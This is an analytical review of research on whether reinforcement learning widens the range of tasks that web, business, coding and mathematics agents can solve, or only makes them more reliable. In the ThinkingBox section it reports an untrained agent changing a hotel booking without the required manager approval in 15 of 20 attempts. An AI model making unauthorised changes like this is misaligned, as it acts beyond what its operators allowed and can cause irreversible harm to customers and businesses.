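With ten attempts per task, the imitation-trained Llama might have nearly matched the 44.8% that the final model reached after reinforcement learning. Golubev and colleagues' fine-tuned coding agent also solved about 20% of its tasks with one attempt, and 43% with ten. This estimate assumes that the web agent would improve at a similar rate.

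The gains also varied widely between sites. On the code-hosting site, reinforcement learning raised Llama's success from 6.7% to 56.7% (from 2 to 17 tasks, if there were 30, as the percentages suggest). On the map site, its success fell from 33.3% to 23.1%. Since the training tasks came from the same websites, the agent may have learned a few facts about each site that are useful for many tasks, such as which page holds a certain setting. The starting model can't build up such knowledge across separate attempts. Giving it a short guide to each site in the prompt would show how much of the gain this knowledge explains.

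### When a low score reflects the action format

A starting score of 6% can mean that the model doesn't know how to do the tasks, or that it can't reliably write actions the browser program accepts. When Wei, Yao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-3B without first training it by imitation, its success rate fell slightly. They suggest that the model often wrote incomplete actions, such as ones missing a required argument, and so rarely earned a reward to learn from. Because small formatting errors add up over a long attempt, an agent that learns the format can improve a great deal without knowing anything more about websites.

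Changing the prompt alone also made a large difference to success rates. When Wei, Yao and colleagues asked models to write down their thinking before each action, the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.9% to 36.9%. Qwen2.5-3B's success rate rose from 3.2% to 6.1%, and its average number of turns rose from 6 to 17. Allowing more turns also improved success, so the prompt without this instruction had probably led the models to give up too early.

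Some developers now teach the format separately. NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking*, a guide to training coding agents, begins with a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards single tool calls for matching the arguments of a reference call. The agent works on whole tasks only in the next stage. The data company Surge AI added supervised fine-tuning for a different reason. The starting model failed most of the company's tasks even with several attempts, which left too few successes for reinforcement learning.

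Learning the action format and other basic conventions probably explains much of the improvement from imitation in WebAgent-R1. Qwen and Llama differ in size, yet both scored about 20% after imitating the same demonstrations, perhaps because imitation fixed the same problem in both. The later gains from reinforcement learning are harder to explain this way, because the models had already seen thousands of correctly written actions. An experimenter could test the format explanation by restricting the starting model's output to valid actions and sampling it many times.

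A low score doesn't always indicate a format problem. Mercor (2026) raised the single-attempt success of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from 16.1% to 27.3% on 480 tasks based on professional work. This model is far larger and so less likely to make syntax errors in tool calls, but the result again covers only single attempts.

### Building long tasks from short skills

In November 2026, Feng, Bo and colleagues tried to make successes less rare by reusing the useful parts of failed attempts (*From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*). For example, an agent asked to find a shop's orders with a certain status might open the order page correctly and then get lost. Ordinary training with a single final reward treats that attempt as a complete failure.

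Their method, SCOPE, saves the part that worked:

- A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main experiments, divides each attempt into subtasks and judges from the page changes whether each one succeeded. It stores the successful parts as skills and the others as failures.
- The skills connect page states, so together they form a map of places the agent knows how to reach. The second model picks a promising state, and the program replays the skills that lead there.
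- The agent continues from that state. For its next action, it either sees a summary of earlier failures from the same point or takes an action supplied by the second model.

After several rounds, the agent learns to imitate the complete successful attempts assembled this way. Unlike GRPO, this last step doesn't lower the probability of failed attempts. The final reward only determines which attempts the agent imitates.

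Returning to a saved state greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. In the earlier example of a 20-step task with even odds at each step, an agent that always starts from the beginning succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the program could save every correct step, the agent would need about 40 tries in total, two for each step. Feng and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, assuming that the agent has at least some fixed chance of making each correct decision, so the proof applies to tasks whose individual steps the agent can already do. On such tasks, SCOPE could produce expansion by combining steps that the agent would almost never get all right in one attempt.

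The table gives single-attempt success for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. WebVoyager uses live websites, and WebShop is a simulated shop.

| Training | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.9 | 33.4 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 40.9 | 37.3 | 68.0 |
| SCOPE | 54.3 | 42.8 | 85.2 |

On WebArena-Lite, fine-tuning on ordinary successful attempts accounts for 26 of the 39 points gained after imitation. That method uses only training tasks the agent already solves by itself, so the 13 points SCOPE adds are more interesting. SCOPE also beat GRPO on WebShop, where GRPO scored 76.2%.

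Feng and colleagues' strongest baseline on WebArena-Lite is WebRL, at 45.8%. This figure is higher than the 42.4% above because their results exclude the map site. WebAgent-R1's published scores on the other four sites work out to about 51%, so SCOPE leads WebAgent-R1 by roughly three points.

The best evidence that SCOPE reaches new tasks comes from the training attempts. With the same number of attempts, SCOPE found more successes than a method that started from the beginning each time, and its advantage was clear on longer tasks. On WebArena, SCOPE needed no more computation than ordinary sampling, using about 22,200 model calls for Llama compared with 23,300. These results show that SCOPE searches more efficiently, but not that the starting model would have failed the same tasks after hundreds of ordinary attempts.

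The test scores can't show this either, because Feng and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the agent always chose the most probable token. If the agent gives the right action at a decisive step a 45% probability and the wrong one 55%, it will fail every time, and training that only swaps those probabilities will make it succeed every time. A better test would sample the imitation-trained agent many times on each task that only the SCOPE-trained agent solved. WebShop would be a good place to start, because attempts there take few resources and are easy to repeat.

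### Twenty attempts at each business task

ThinkingBox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), tests agents on 507 tasks that involve changing business records. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at an online bank and a consulting firm. Another language model plays the customer or employee, while the agent looks up and edits records. An attempt succeeds only if the final database has exactly the expected changes, and a few tasks are also graded on what the agent told the user.

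Microsoft's researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO for 50 steps on 187 separate tasks. They ran the model 20 times on every test task both before and after training, for a total of 10,140 attempts each time. The counts after training come from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the team's results. The table also includes two other models for comparison.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
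|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 60.8% | 446 | 107 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same average success, but Kimi K3 solves 116 more tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solves 163 more every time. Similar averages can therefore come from solving most tasks sometimes or fewer tasks every time.

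Training made Qwen more reliable without expanding the set of tasks it could solve. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which requires a manager's approval. The starting model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, while the trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20. According to PyTorchKR, every record was correct in 5 attempts before training and 19 afterwards. Despite this large improvement, the task does not count as newly solved, because the starting model had already solved it at least once.

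The number of tasks that Qwen never solved rose from 54 to 61. This is a net change, so it doesn't show how many tasks went from no successes to some. If five did, for example, then twelve went the other way. The increase may also be due to chance. Even if only two tasks went from no successes to some and nine went the other way, a split that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if training had no effect.

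The lack of an increase is still informative, because sharpening alone can raise the number of tasks solved within 20 attempts. Evidently, either training made few very hard tasks easier, or the model stopped solving about as many tasks as it started solving.

The choice of training tasks may explain this. The team first ran the starting model several times on each candidate task to estimate its success rate, then dropped tasks where the rate was most likely below 8% or at least 90%. Under their formula, a task with no successes in eight attempts would be dropped, while one with a single success would stay. Dropping the hardest tasks avoids wasting computation on groups in which every attempt fails, but it also means the model gets no direct practice on the tasks where expansion would be easiest to see. The ThinkingBox result therefore applies to training concentrated on tasks the model already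 solves sometimes, and leaves open whether multi-turn training can go further.

Microsoft's researchers interpret the result as sharpening, according to PyTorchKR. They suggest that the model came to favour methods that work repeatedly and lost some less probable ones, much as Yue and colleagues found in single-turn training. But a task that the starting model failed 20 times could still have a success rate of up to 14%, so that model could probably solve some of its 54 unsolved tasks with more attempts.

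The smaller Qwen3.5-9B would have been a better test of whether training expands what a model can solve, because before training it failed all 20 attempts at 359 of the 507 tasks. A lighter form of training raised its average success rate from 5.7% to 13.3%, but that gain could have come entirely from the other 29.2% of tasks, which it had already solved at least once.

For business software, an agent's reliability may matter more than how many tasks it can solve at least once. The benchmark restores the database after every attempt, but a company can't undo a refund a customer has already received. If an agent succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts and makes an unauthorised change in the other 15, letting it try until it succeeds would be worse than not using it.

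### What reinforcement learning added after imitation

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, measured the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning separately and found that they differed. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on everyday computer tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, inside existing harnesses including OpenClaw and Codex. The model first imitated 892 successful attempts by a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, and then trained with GRPO on 343 tasks. The next table shows its results, in percent, on the ClawEval benchmark with three attempts per task.

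| Stage | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.8 | 14.3 |
| After imitation | 52.1 | 21.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 31.7 |

Imitation mainly increased the number of tasks the model could solve at least once, while reinforcement learning mainly made it more consistent. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark of 161 tasks, in which case reinforcement learning raised the number of tasks solved on every attempt by 16, but the number solved at least once by only 6. With just three attempts per task, sharpening (making solutions the model could already produce more likely) could easily explain those 6.

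Imitation may have extended the range of tasks the model could solve partly by passing on the stronger model's knowledge, as in Cai and colleagues' curriculum. It may also have taught the model to use tools better, since the starting model had probably seen few tasks in these harnesses. Sampling the starting model more than three times would help to separate these two explanations.

Yu and colleagues also found that, after reinforcement learning, the agent checked its own work more, used more of the tools a task required, and was better at finishing plans with several steps. These changes can all raise the success rate without giving the model any new skill. For example, an agent that can already update a ticket and send an email may still fail a task because it forgets to send the email.

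Error recovery remained weak, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that training made a small agent better at correcting failed tool calls. The tasks may explain the difference, since correcting the arguments of one call is easier than recovering when a plan goes wrong in the middle of a long job. The training procedure may also have contributed. Yu and colleagues discard attempts that end in a crash or timeout because the cause is often outside the model's control, but this may leave an agent unpenalized when it repeats a failing step until time runs out.

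Poor recovery could also limit which tasks an agent can solve. In ThinkingBox, 79% of the untrained Qwen3.8-27B's failed attempts contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search from which the model did not recover. These errors may not have caused every failure, because the category includes attempts in which other things also went wrong. But if a task nearly always produces an error, an agent that rarely recovers will rarely solve it, however reliably it handles the other steps.

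## Where the cases agree and differ, and how far single-turn findings carry over

After training, some agents can solve tasks that their starting models missed, while others only become more reliable. The experiments in the table also differ in starting model, tasks, number of attempts and sampling. The first two rows are single-turn experiments.

| Experiment | Starting model | Tasks | Largest k | Turns and sampling | Newly solved tasks |
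|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | pretrained and instruction-tuned models | mathematics, programming, images | 1,024 | one response | 0 and 1 on two small sets |
| Wu and colleagues, on ProRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | mathematics, puzzles and others | 16,384 | one response | 48 gained, 175 lost |
| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | two-step search questions | 64 | 5 searches; temperature 0.7 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
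| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | mazes, programming, tools, databases, terminal | 128 | 10 to 70 turns; temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | no count; trained models ahead on average |
| Szot and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | LeetCode problems used in training | 2,048 | 2 programs; mixed temperatures in training | no count; scores imply at least 4% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, fine-tuned on its own successes | software repositories | 10 | often dozens of turns | net gain of 77 |
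| ThinkingBox | Qwen3.8-27B | business records | 20 | conversation with a simulated user | net loss of 7 |

The number of attempts could explain part of the disagreement. Most of the agent experiments that favour expansion stop at 128 attempts or fewer, and some of Yue and colleagues' trained models fell behind their base models only after hundreds. With a limit of ten attempts, several of those single-turn models would also have appeared to surpass what their base models could reach. But the ThinkingBox agent had already lost its lead at 20 attempts, and Szot and colleagues' agent kept its lead through 2,048.

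The choice of tasks may explain those two exceptions. Szot and colleagues measured expansion on the problems their agent had been trained on, where it is easiest to achieve. Microsoft's researchers tested on separate tasks, and they had removed tasks the model almost never solved from the training set.

The starting models also differ, since Yue and colleagues began their mathematics runs from pretrained models, whereas all the agents in the table began from models with some post-training. If that earlier training had already made a model's attempts less varied, some of the loss that Yue and colleagues observed would have happened before the agent experiment began. The trained agent would then have been compared with a weaker baseline at large k.

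A cleaner experiment would train one model on one set of problems, with and without interaction. Research on mathematics agents comes closest.

### Mathematics agents that run code

These agents face the same kind of problem as Yue and colleagues' models, with one question and one final answer. But they can write a Python program, read its output and continue reasoning, so a single-turn problem becomes a multi-turn task.

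In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models this way. They first fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 tool-use trajectories, then compared three versions of GRPO. The plain version tightly limits how much one update can raise a token's probability and strongly penalises drift from a reference model. The other two allow larger increases and penalise overlong responses. The researchers measured pass@32 and average@32 (the mean success rate over 32 attempts) on the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions.

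With the looser versions, the average and pass@32 both rose by more than 10%. With plain GRPO, pass@32 fell as the average improved, the same trade-off seen in single-turn training. Access to a tool therefore doesn't prevent training from narrowing the range of problems a model can solve, and the outcome depends heavily on the details of the algorithm. For Qwen3-4B, the best version raised the average on AIME24 from 33.2% to 70.9%, while plain GRPO reached 54.7%.

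The rise in pass@32 is weak evidence of expansion. With only 30 questions, a 10% rise over the starting score amounts to two or three questions, and 32 attempts are few. DAPO, which introduced the looser limit on increases, also produced a text-only model that led on AIME24 with few attempts but fell behind with more.

Fine-tuning affected pass@32 more than reinforcement learning did. Qwen3-4B's pass@32 on AIME24 was 35.2% after fine-tuning on artificial trajectories, in which tool calls replaced parts of existing solutions, and 75.7% after fine-tuning on real ones.

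Much of the later gain in average success also only recovered performance lost to an unfamiliar format. Before any of this training, Qwen3-4B solved 63.3% of AIME24 in ordinary text but only 17.9% with tools. Fine-tuning raised the tool score to 33.2%. About four fifths of the later rise to 70.9% only brought the model back to its text-only score. On AIME25, where the text-only score was 47.4%, the share was a little under half.

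### Separating the tool from the training

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a tool can put new solutions within a model's reach. If an answer depends on a random string of m bits that only the tool can compute, a model with the tool can get the string by calling it. Without the tool, the same model has to guess, with a 2^−m chance of being right, or about one in 18 quintillion for 64 bits.

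The second argument is that some computations are too long to write out. A program that checks ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens, but a written check of every case would overflow any model's context. Both arguments compare the same language model with and without the tool. They don't show that training expands what an agent can do, because that would mean comparing the trained agent with a starting model that also has the tool.

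Lin and Xu's experiment changes the tool and the training together. They trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 problems and compared it with the untrained model working in text. On 512 hard olympiad problems, with 256 attempts at each, the trained agent solved 15.4% (about 79) that the untrained model did not, and failed on 1.8% (about 9) that the untrained model solved. The tool could have produced most of this difference. Lin and Xu had also trained a text-only model on the same problems with the same algorithm. A pass@k curve for that model, and another for the untrained model with Python, would separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

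*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) separates the effect of the tool from the effect of training by testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning, each with and without code. On four sets of competition problems, the base model with code had the highest pass@k at large k, above the trained model with code. The tool widened the range of problems the model could solve. Training made the model succeed more often but reduced some of that range. This matches Yue and colleagues' single-turn result in a setting with interaction, and is the best evidence that interaction alone does not overturn it.

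The agents barely interacted, though. The trained model averaged 1.5 pieces of code per correct response and 2.1 per incorrect one, and training allowed at most four rounds. An agent that makes one or two tool calls has few chances to improve at long chains of actions. Lucky guesses may also have helped the untrained model on AIME.

More interaction might not have helped with problems like these. When Lin and Xu encouraged their agent to run code earlier, the average number of code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME25 stayed about the same.

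### A training run that stopped improving

In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a possible ceiling set by pretraining. They started with the pretrained Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned it to follow instructions and call tools without teaching it to reason, and then trained it to solve mathematics problems with Python. Over 510 steps, the model's single-attempt success on AIME24 rose from 3.3% to 80.6%. Another team had trained the same pretrained model without tools for 2,000 steps and reached 45.2%.

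When Shang and colleagues continued training past step 510, the model's behaviour and rewards collapsed. They tried a higher temperature, longer responses, more tool calls, a looser limit on probability increases and a reset of the optimiser, but none of these worked. They hypothesise that their method can't reliably extend reasoning beyond what the model acquired in pretraining, citing Yue and colleagues in support.

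A collapse in rewards is odd evidence that the model had reached a ceiling, because a model that had learned everything it could would be expected to level off. Falling rewards mean that training was destroying skills the model already had. The scores of Alibaba's own Qwen3-14B, which was built from the same pretrained model by a different route, do favour a ceiling. It scores 79.3% on AIME24 and 70.4% on AIME25, almost the same as the agent's 80.6% and 69.8%. But the two models could have similar averages while solving different questions. A direct test would be to sample the fine-tuned starting model thousands of times and check whether the final agent solves any question that the starting model never does.

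### Why agents might gain more

Small improvements at each step multiply over a long task. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that GRPO's lead appears only when the agent has enough turns, and the lack of expansion in mathematics agents that call a tool once or twice. But long written solutions also require many correct steps, and the starting models still caught up on those. The search agent also fits the explanation poorly, because Zhai and colleagues found that the starting and trained models both levelled off at two searches, so GRPO had not taught the agent to use longer chains. If agents do differ from single-turn models, compounding is probably only part of the reason.

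Information from the environment is another possible explanation. Yu and colleagues argue that tool results bring outside information into training, so the model learns from more than its own text. But the starting model receives the same kind of results at test time, so the information can give the trained agent an advantage only if training has taught it to use results better or has left useful facts in its parameters. The web agents may have learned such facts, because they trained on the same sites used in the tests. Testing them on unfamiliar sites would show how much of their gain depends on those facts.

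The strongest direct evidence is for recovery from errors. Given identical histories, Zhu and colleagues' trained agent corrected more real tool failures than its starting model did. An agent often gets an error message, whereas a single-turn model has to detect its mistakes without one.

This could also explain why mathematics agents behave differently. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, 39.4% of the trained model's correct responses contained code that failed to run. In most of those, even the final piece of code failed, so the model must usually have found the answer some other way. Only about 5% of correct responses had an early failure followed by a final piece of code that ran. In a terminal or on a website, a failed command usually leaves the task undone, so learning to recover should matter much more.

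Ordinary GRPO may even make recovery more necessary, because it rewards everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes. Shang and colleagues found that the share of failed tool calls in correct attempts stopped falling at about 10% for one model and 15% for another. They then generated 32 attempts per problem and trained on 16, favouring correct attempts with few tool errors and choosing failed attempts at random. Errors continued to fall, responses became shorter and accuracy rose.

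When a model is unfamiliar with a format, training can produce large gains without adding any new problem-solving skill, as Qwen3-4B's scores with and without tools show. Learning the format probably explains much of the early improvement in web agents, but less of the gain in Zhu and colleagues' study, a gain that disappeared when turns were scarce.

### Training that narrows or damages an agent

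Multi-turn training sometimes makes an agent worse or leads it to stop using tools. When Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model that already reasoned at length, its tool calls gradually fell to zero. Before training, the model already scored well with few tool calls, and training on mathematics gave little incentive to make more.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a less visible failure that they call template collapse. The agent's reasoning looks varied but is much the same whatever the task. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, and it can miss this problem. If X is the input and Z the reasoning,

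H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

Here H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z|X) is its variety for a given input, and I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, I(X;Z) falls towards zero while H(Z|X) stays high.

To detect this, Wang and colleagues calculate how probable each piece of reasoning from a batch of tasks would be under every task in the batch. They then check how often the probability is highest for the task the reasoning was written for. With 64 tasks, reasoning that ignores the input would match its own task only 1.6% of the time. One of their measures of this kind had a moderate positive correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while entropy measures had slightly negative correlations.

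Their explanation starts from tasks where rewards vary little between attempts. The reward-driven part of an update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards, so it is zero when every attempt fails. The penalties for drift and low entropy still apply, and they push the model in much the same way whatever the task. Training on a task the agent always fails can therefore do harm, by making its output depend less on the input.

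Their remedy is to update only on the tasks whose rewards vary most, which improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution. But this also excludes from training the tasks that the agent never solves, so any expansion to those would have to come from practice on other tasks.

Training can also break an agent's output format. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two very small models on 300 questions from BFCL-v3, one of the benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' study. GRPO reduced the success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 3.5% to zero and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 12.5% to 1.5%. The Qwen2.5 model ended up opening a tool call and immediately ending its turn.

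Hao and colleagues attribute this to runaway growth in the probability of a few control tokens, which mark the beginning and end of tool calls and turns. On a second benchmark, the collapsed Qwen2.5 model scored zero in the format used for training but 24.8% in a different format, almost the same as the 26.0% it had scored before training. Most of the skill had survived, but a pass@k comparison in the training format would have shown a drastic loss. Similarly, a format problem in the starting model can create an illusory gain.

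However, the evidence mainly covers single tool calls. The model scored zero on multi-turn tasks in the second format both before and after training, so the test can't show whether any multi-turn skill survived.

Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to failed questions prevented the collapse and brought the two models to 20.0% and 23.3%. Since those solutions came from an external source, the gains don't show what reinforcement learning alone could have reached.

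An agent may also lose skills gradually during a training run that seems to be going well. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent for 500 steps and saved 100 versions of it. The last version solved 2,808 validation questions, but 4,553 questions were each solved by at least three of the versions. Bian and colleagues describe the difference as forgetting.

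Much of the difference may be chance. Each version made one attempt at each question, so the comparison is between one attempt by the last version and a hundred attempts across versions. If every version had an independent 10% chance of solving some question, at least three would almost certainly solve it, while the last one would usually fail. The versions are not independent, and always choosing the most probable token removes ordinary sampling noise, but small changes in the parameters can still change whether an answer is right. Sampling the last version a hundred times would show how many of the questions it missed it can still solve.

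Earlier versions of the agent were useful as teachers. Bian and colleagues had the best version attempt more tasks. Where it failed and an earlier version did better, they trained it to match the earlier version's token probabilities. This raised average accuracy on seven search benchmarks by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the starting model. The agent could therefore still improve after ordinary training had levelled off, though the improvement doesn't prove that it had forgotten the answers.

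### Whether making a rare success common creates a new ability

In the earlier example, more reliable steps raise the success rate on a 20-step task from about one in a million to 12%. Under Zhai and colleagues' formal definition, this is not expansion, because the starting model would eventually succeed. Lin and Xu use a different test, empirical support, which they take from Wu and colleagues and which includes only outputs above a minimum probability. With a minimum of one in 10,000, the same change would count as expansion.

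As written, that test sets a minimum probability for each exact text, and almost every long attempt falls far below any useful minimum. The test works for agents only if the minimum applies to the probability of completing the task in any way.

The practical case for calling the change a new ability is strong. A million attempts at ten minutes each would take 19 years of running time, and someone would also need a reliable way to recognise the one success.

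The reply is that training has raised the limit on what the model can do without removing it. If reinforcement learning only makes the model reliable at steps it already gets right sometimes, the gain on a long task can be enormous, but it ends once all those steps are reliable. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the model gets each of 19 right half the time and the other right once in a billion attempts. Perfecting the 19 easier steps still leaves a success rate of one in a billion. This limit matters most for whether reinforcement learning could keep improving a system indefinitely, as it did for programs that play Go.

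That argument assumes the hard step stays equally hard throughout training, but practice on easier tasks could lead the agent to take that step often enough to be rewarded for it. *KARL*'s search agent improved on questions where it had no successes to learn from, though 16 failed attempts per question are weak evidence that the questions were hard.

There is less evidence that training can keep adding abilities for long. The prolonged single-turn training in ProRL lost more solvable questions than it gained, and Shang and colleagues' run collapsed. For someone deploying an agent, a rise in success rate from one in a million to 12% is in practice a new ability, but it does not imply that more training would keep producing others.

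### Predicting a trained agent from its starting model

If training mainly makes existing successes more common, sampling the starting model should give some idea of how good the trained agent can become. Yu and colleagues argue this directly, saying that reinforcement learning turns pass@k into average success and that the gap between the two limits the possible gain. The table compares the starting model's pass@k with the trained agent's single-attempt success, in percent, for their best version of GRPO and for several earlier cases.

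| Experiment | k | Starting model, pass@k | Trained agent, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, AIME24 | 32 | 75.7 | 70.9 |
| Yu and colleagues, AIME25 | 32 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| Golubev and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 43.0 | 39.0 |
| Zhai and colleagues, both kinds of search question | 64 | 79.5 | 30.7 |
| ThinkingBox | 20 | 89.3 | 60.8 |
| Szot and colleagues, training problems | 2,048 | 69 | 73 |

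In every case but the last, the trained agent stays below the starting model's pass@k. The rule therefore works fairly well as a rough upper limit, but it is a poor forecast because the shortfall ranges from 4 to 49 points. The training method alone can make a large difference. On AIME25, for example, plain GRPO took the same starting model only to 40.9%.

The limit also depends on k, which the argument leaves unspecified. At k = 1, the limit is the starting model's success rate, which would rule out any improvement. With unlimited attempts, it approaches 100%. Yu and colleagues' looser versions of GRPO raised pass@32, so the limit can rise during training.

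The format used for sampling also matters. Qwen3-4B scored 17.9% on AIME24 in the tool format and 63.3% in text only, and the text-only score was much closer to the final agent's. Someone trying to predict an agent's potential should sample the starting model in the format it handles best, with the same tools the trained agent will have.

The prediction is least reliable for long tasks. On the same 20-step task, a thousand attempts by the starting model would almost certainly all fail, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that training could not teach the model to complete it. Starting the model from points partway through the task would give a better forecast, because it would show that the model could already do every step.
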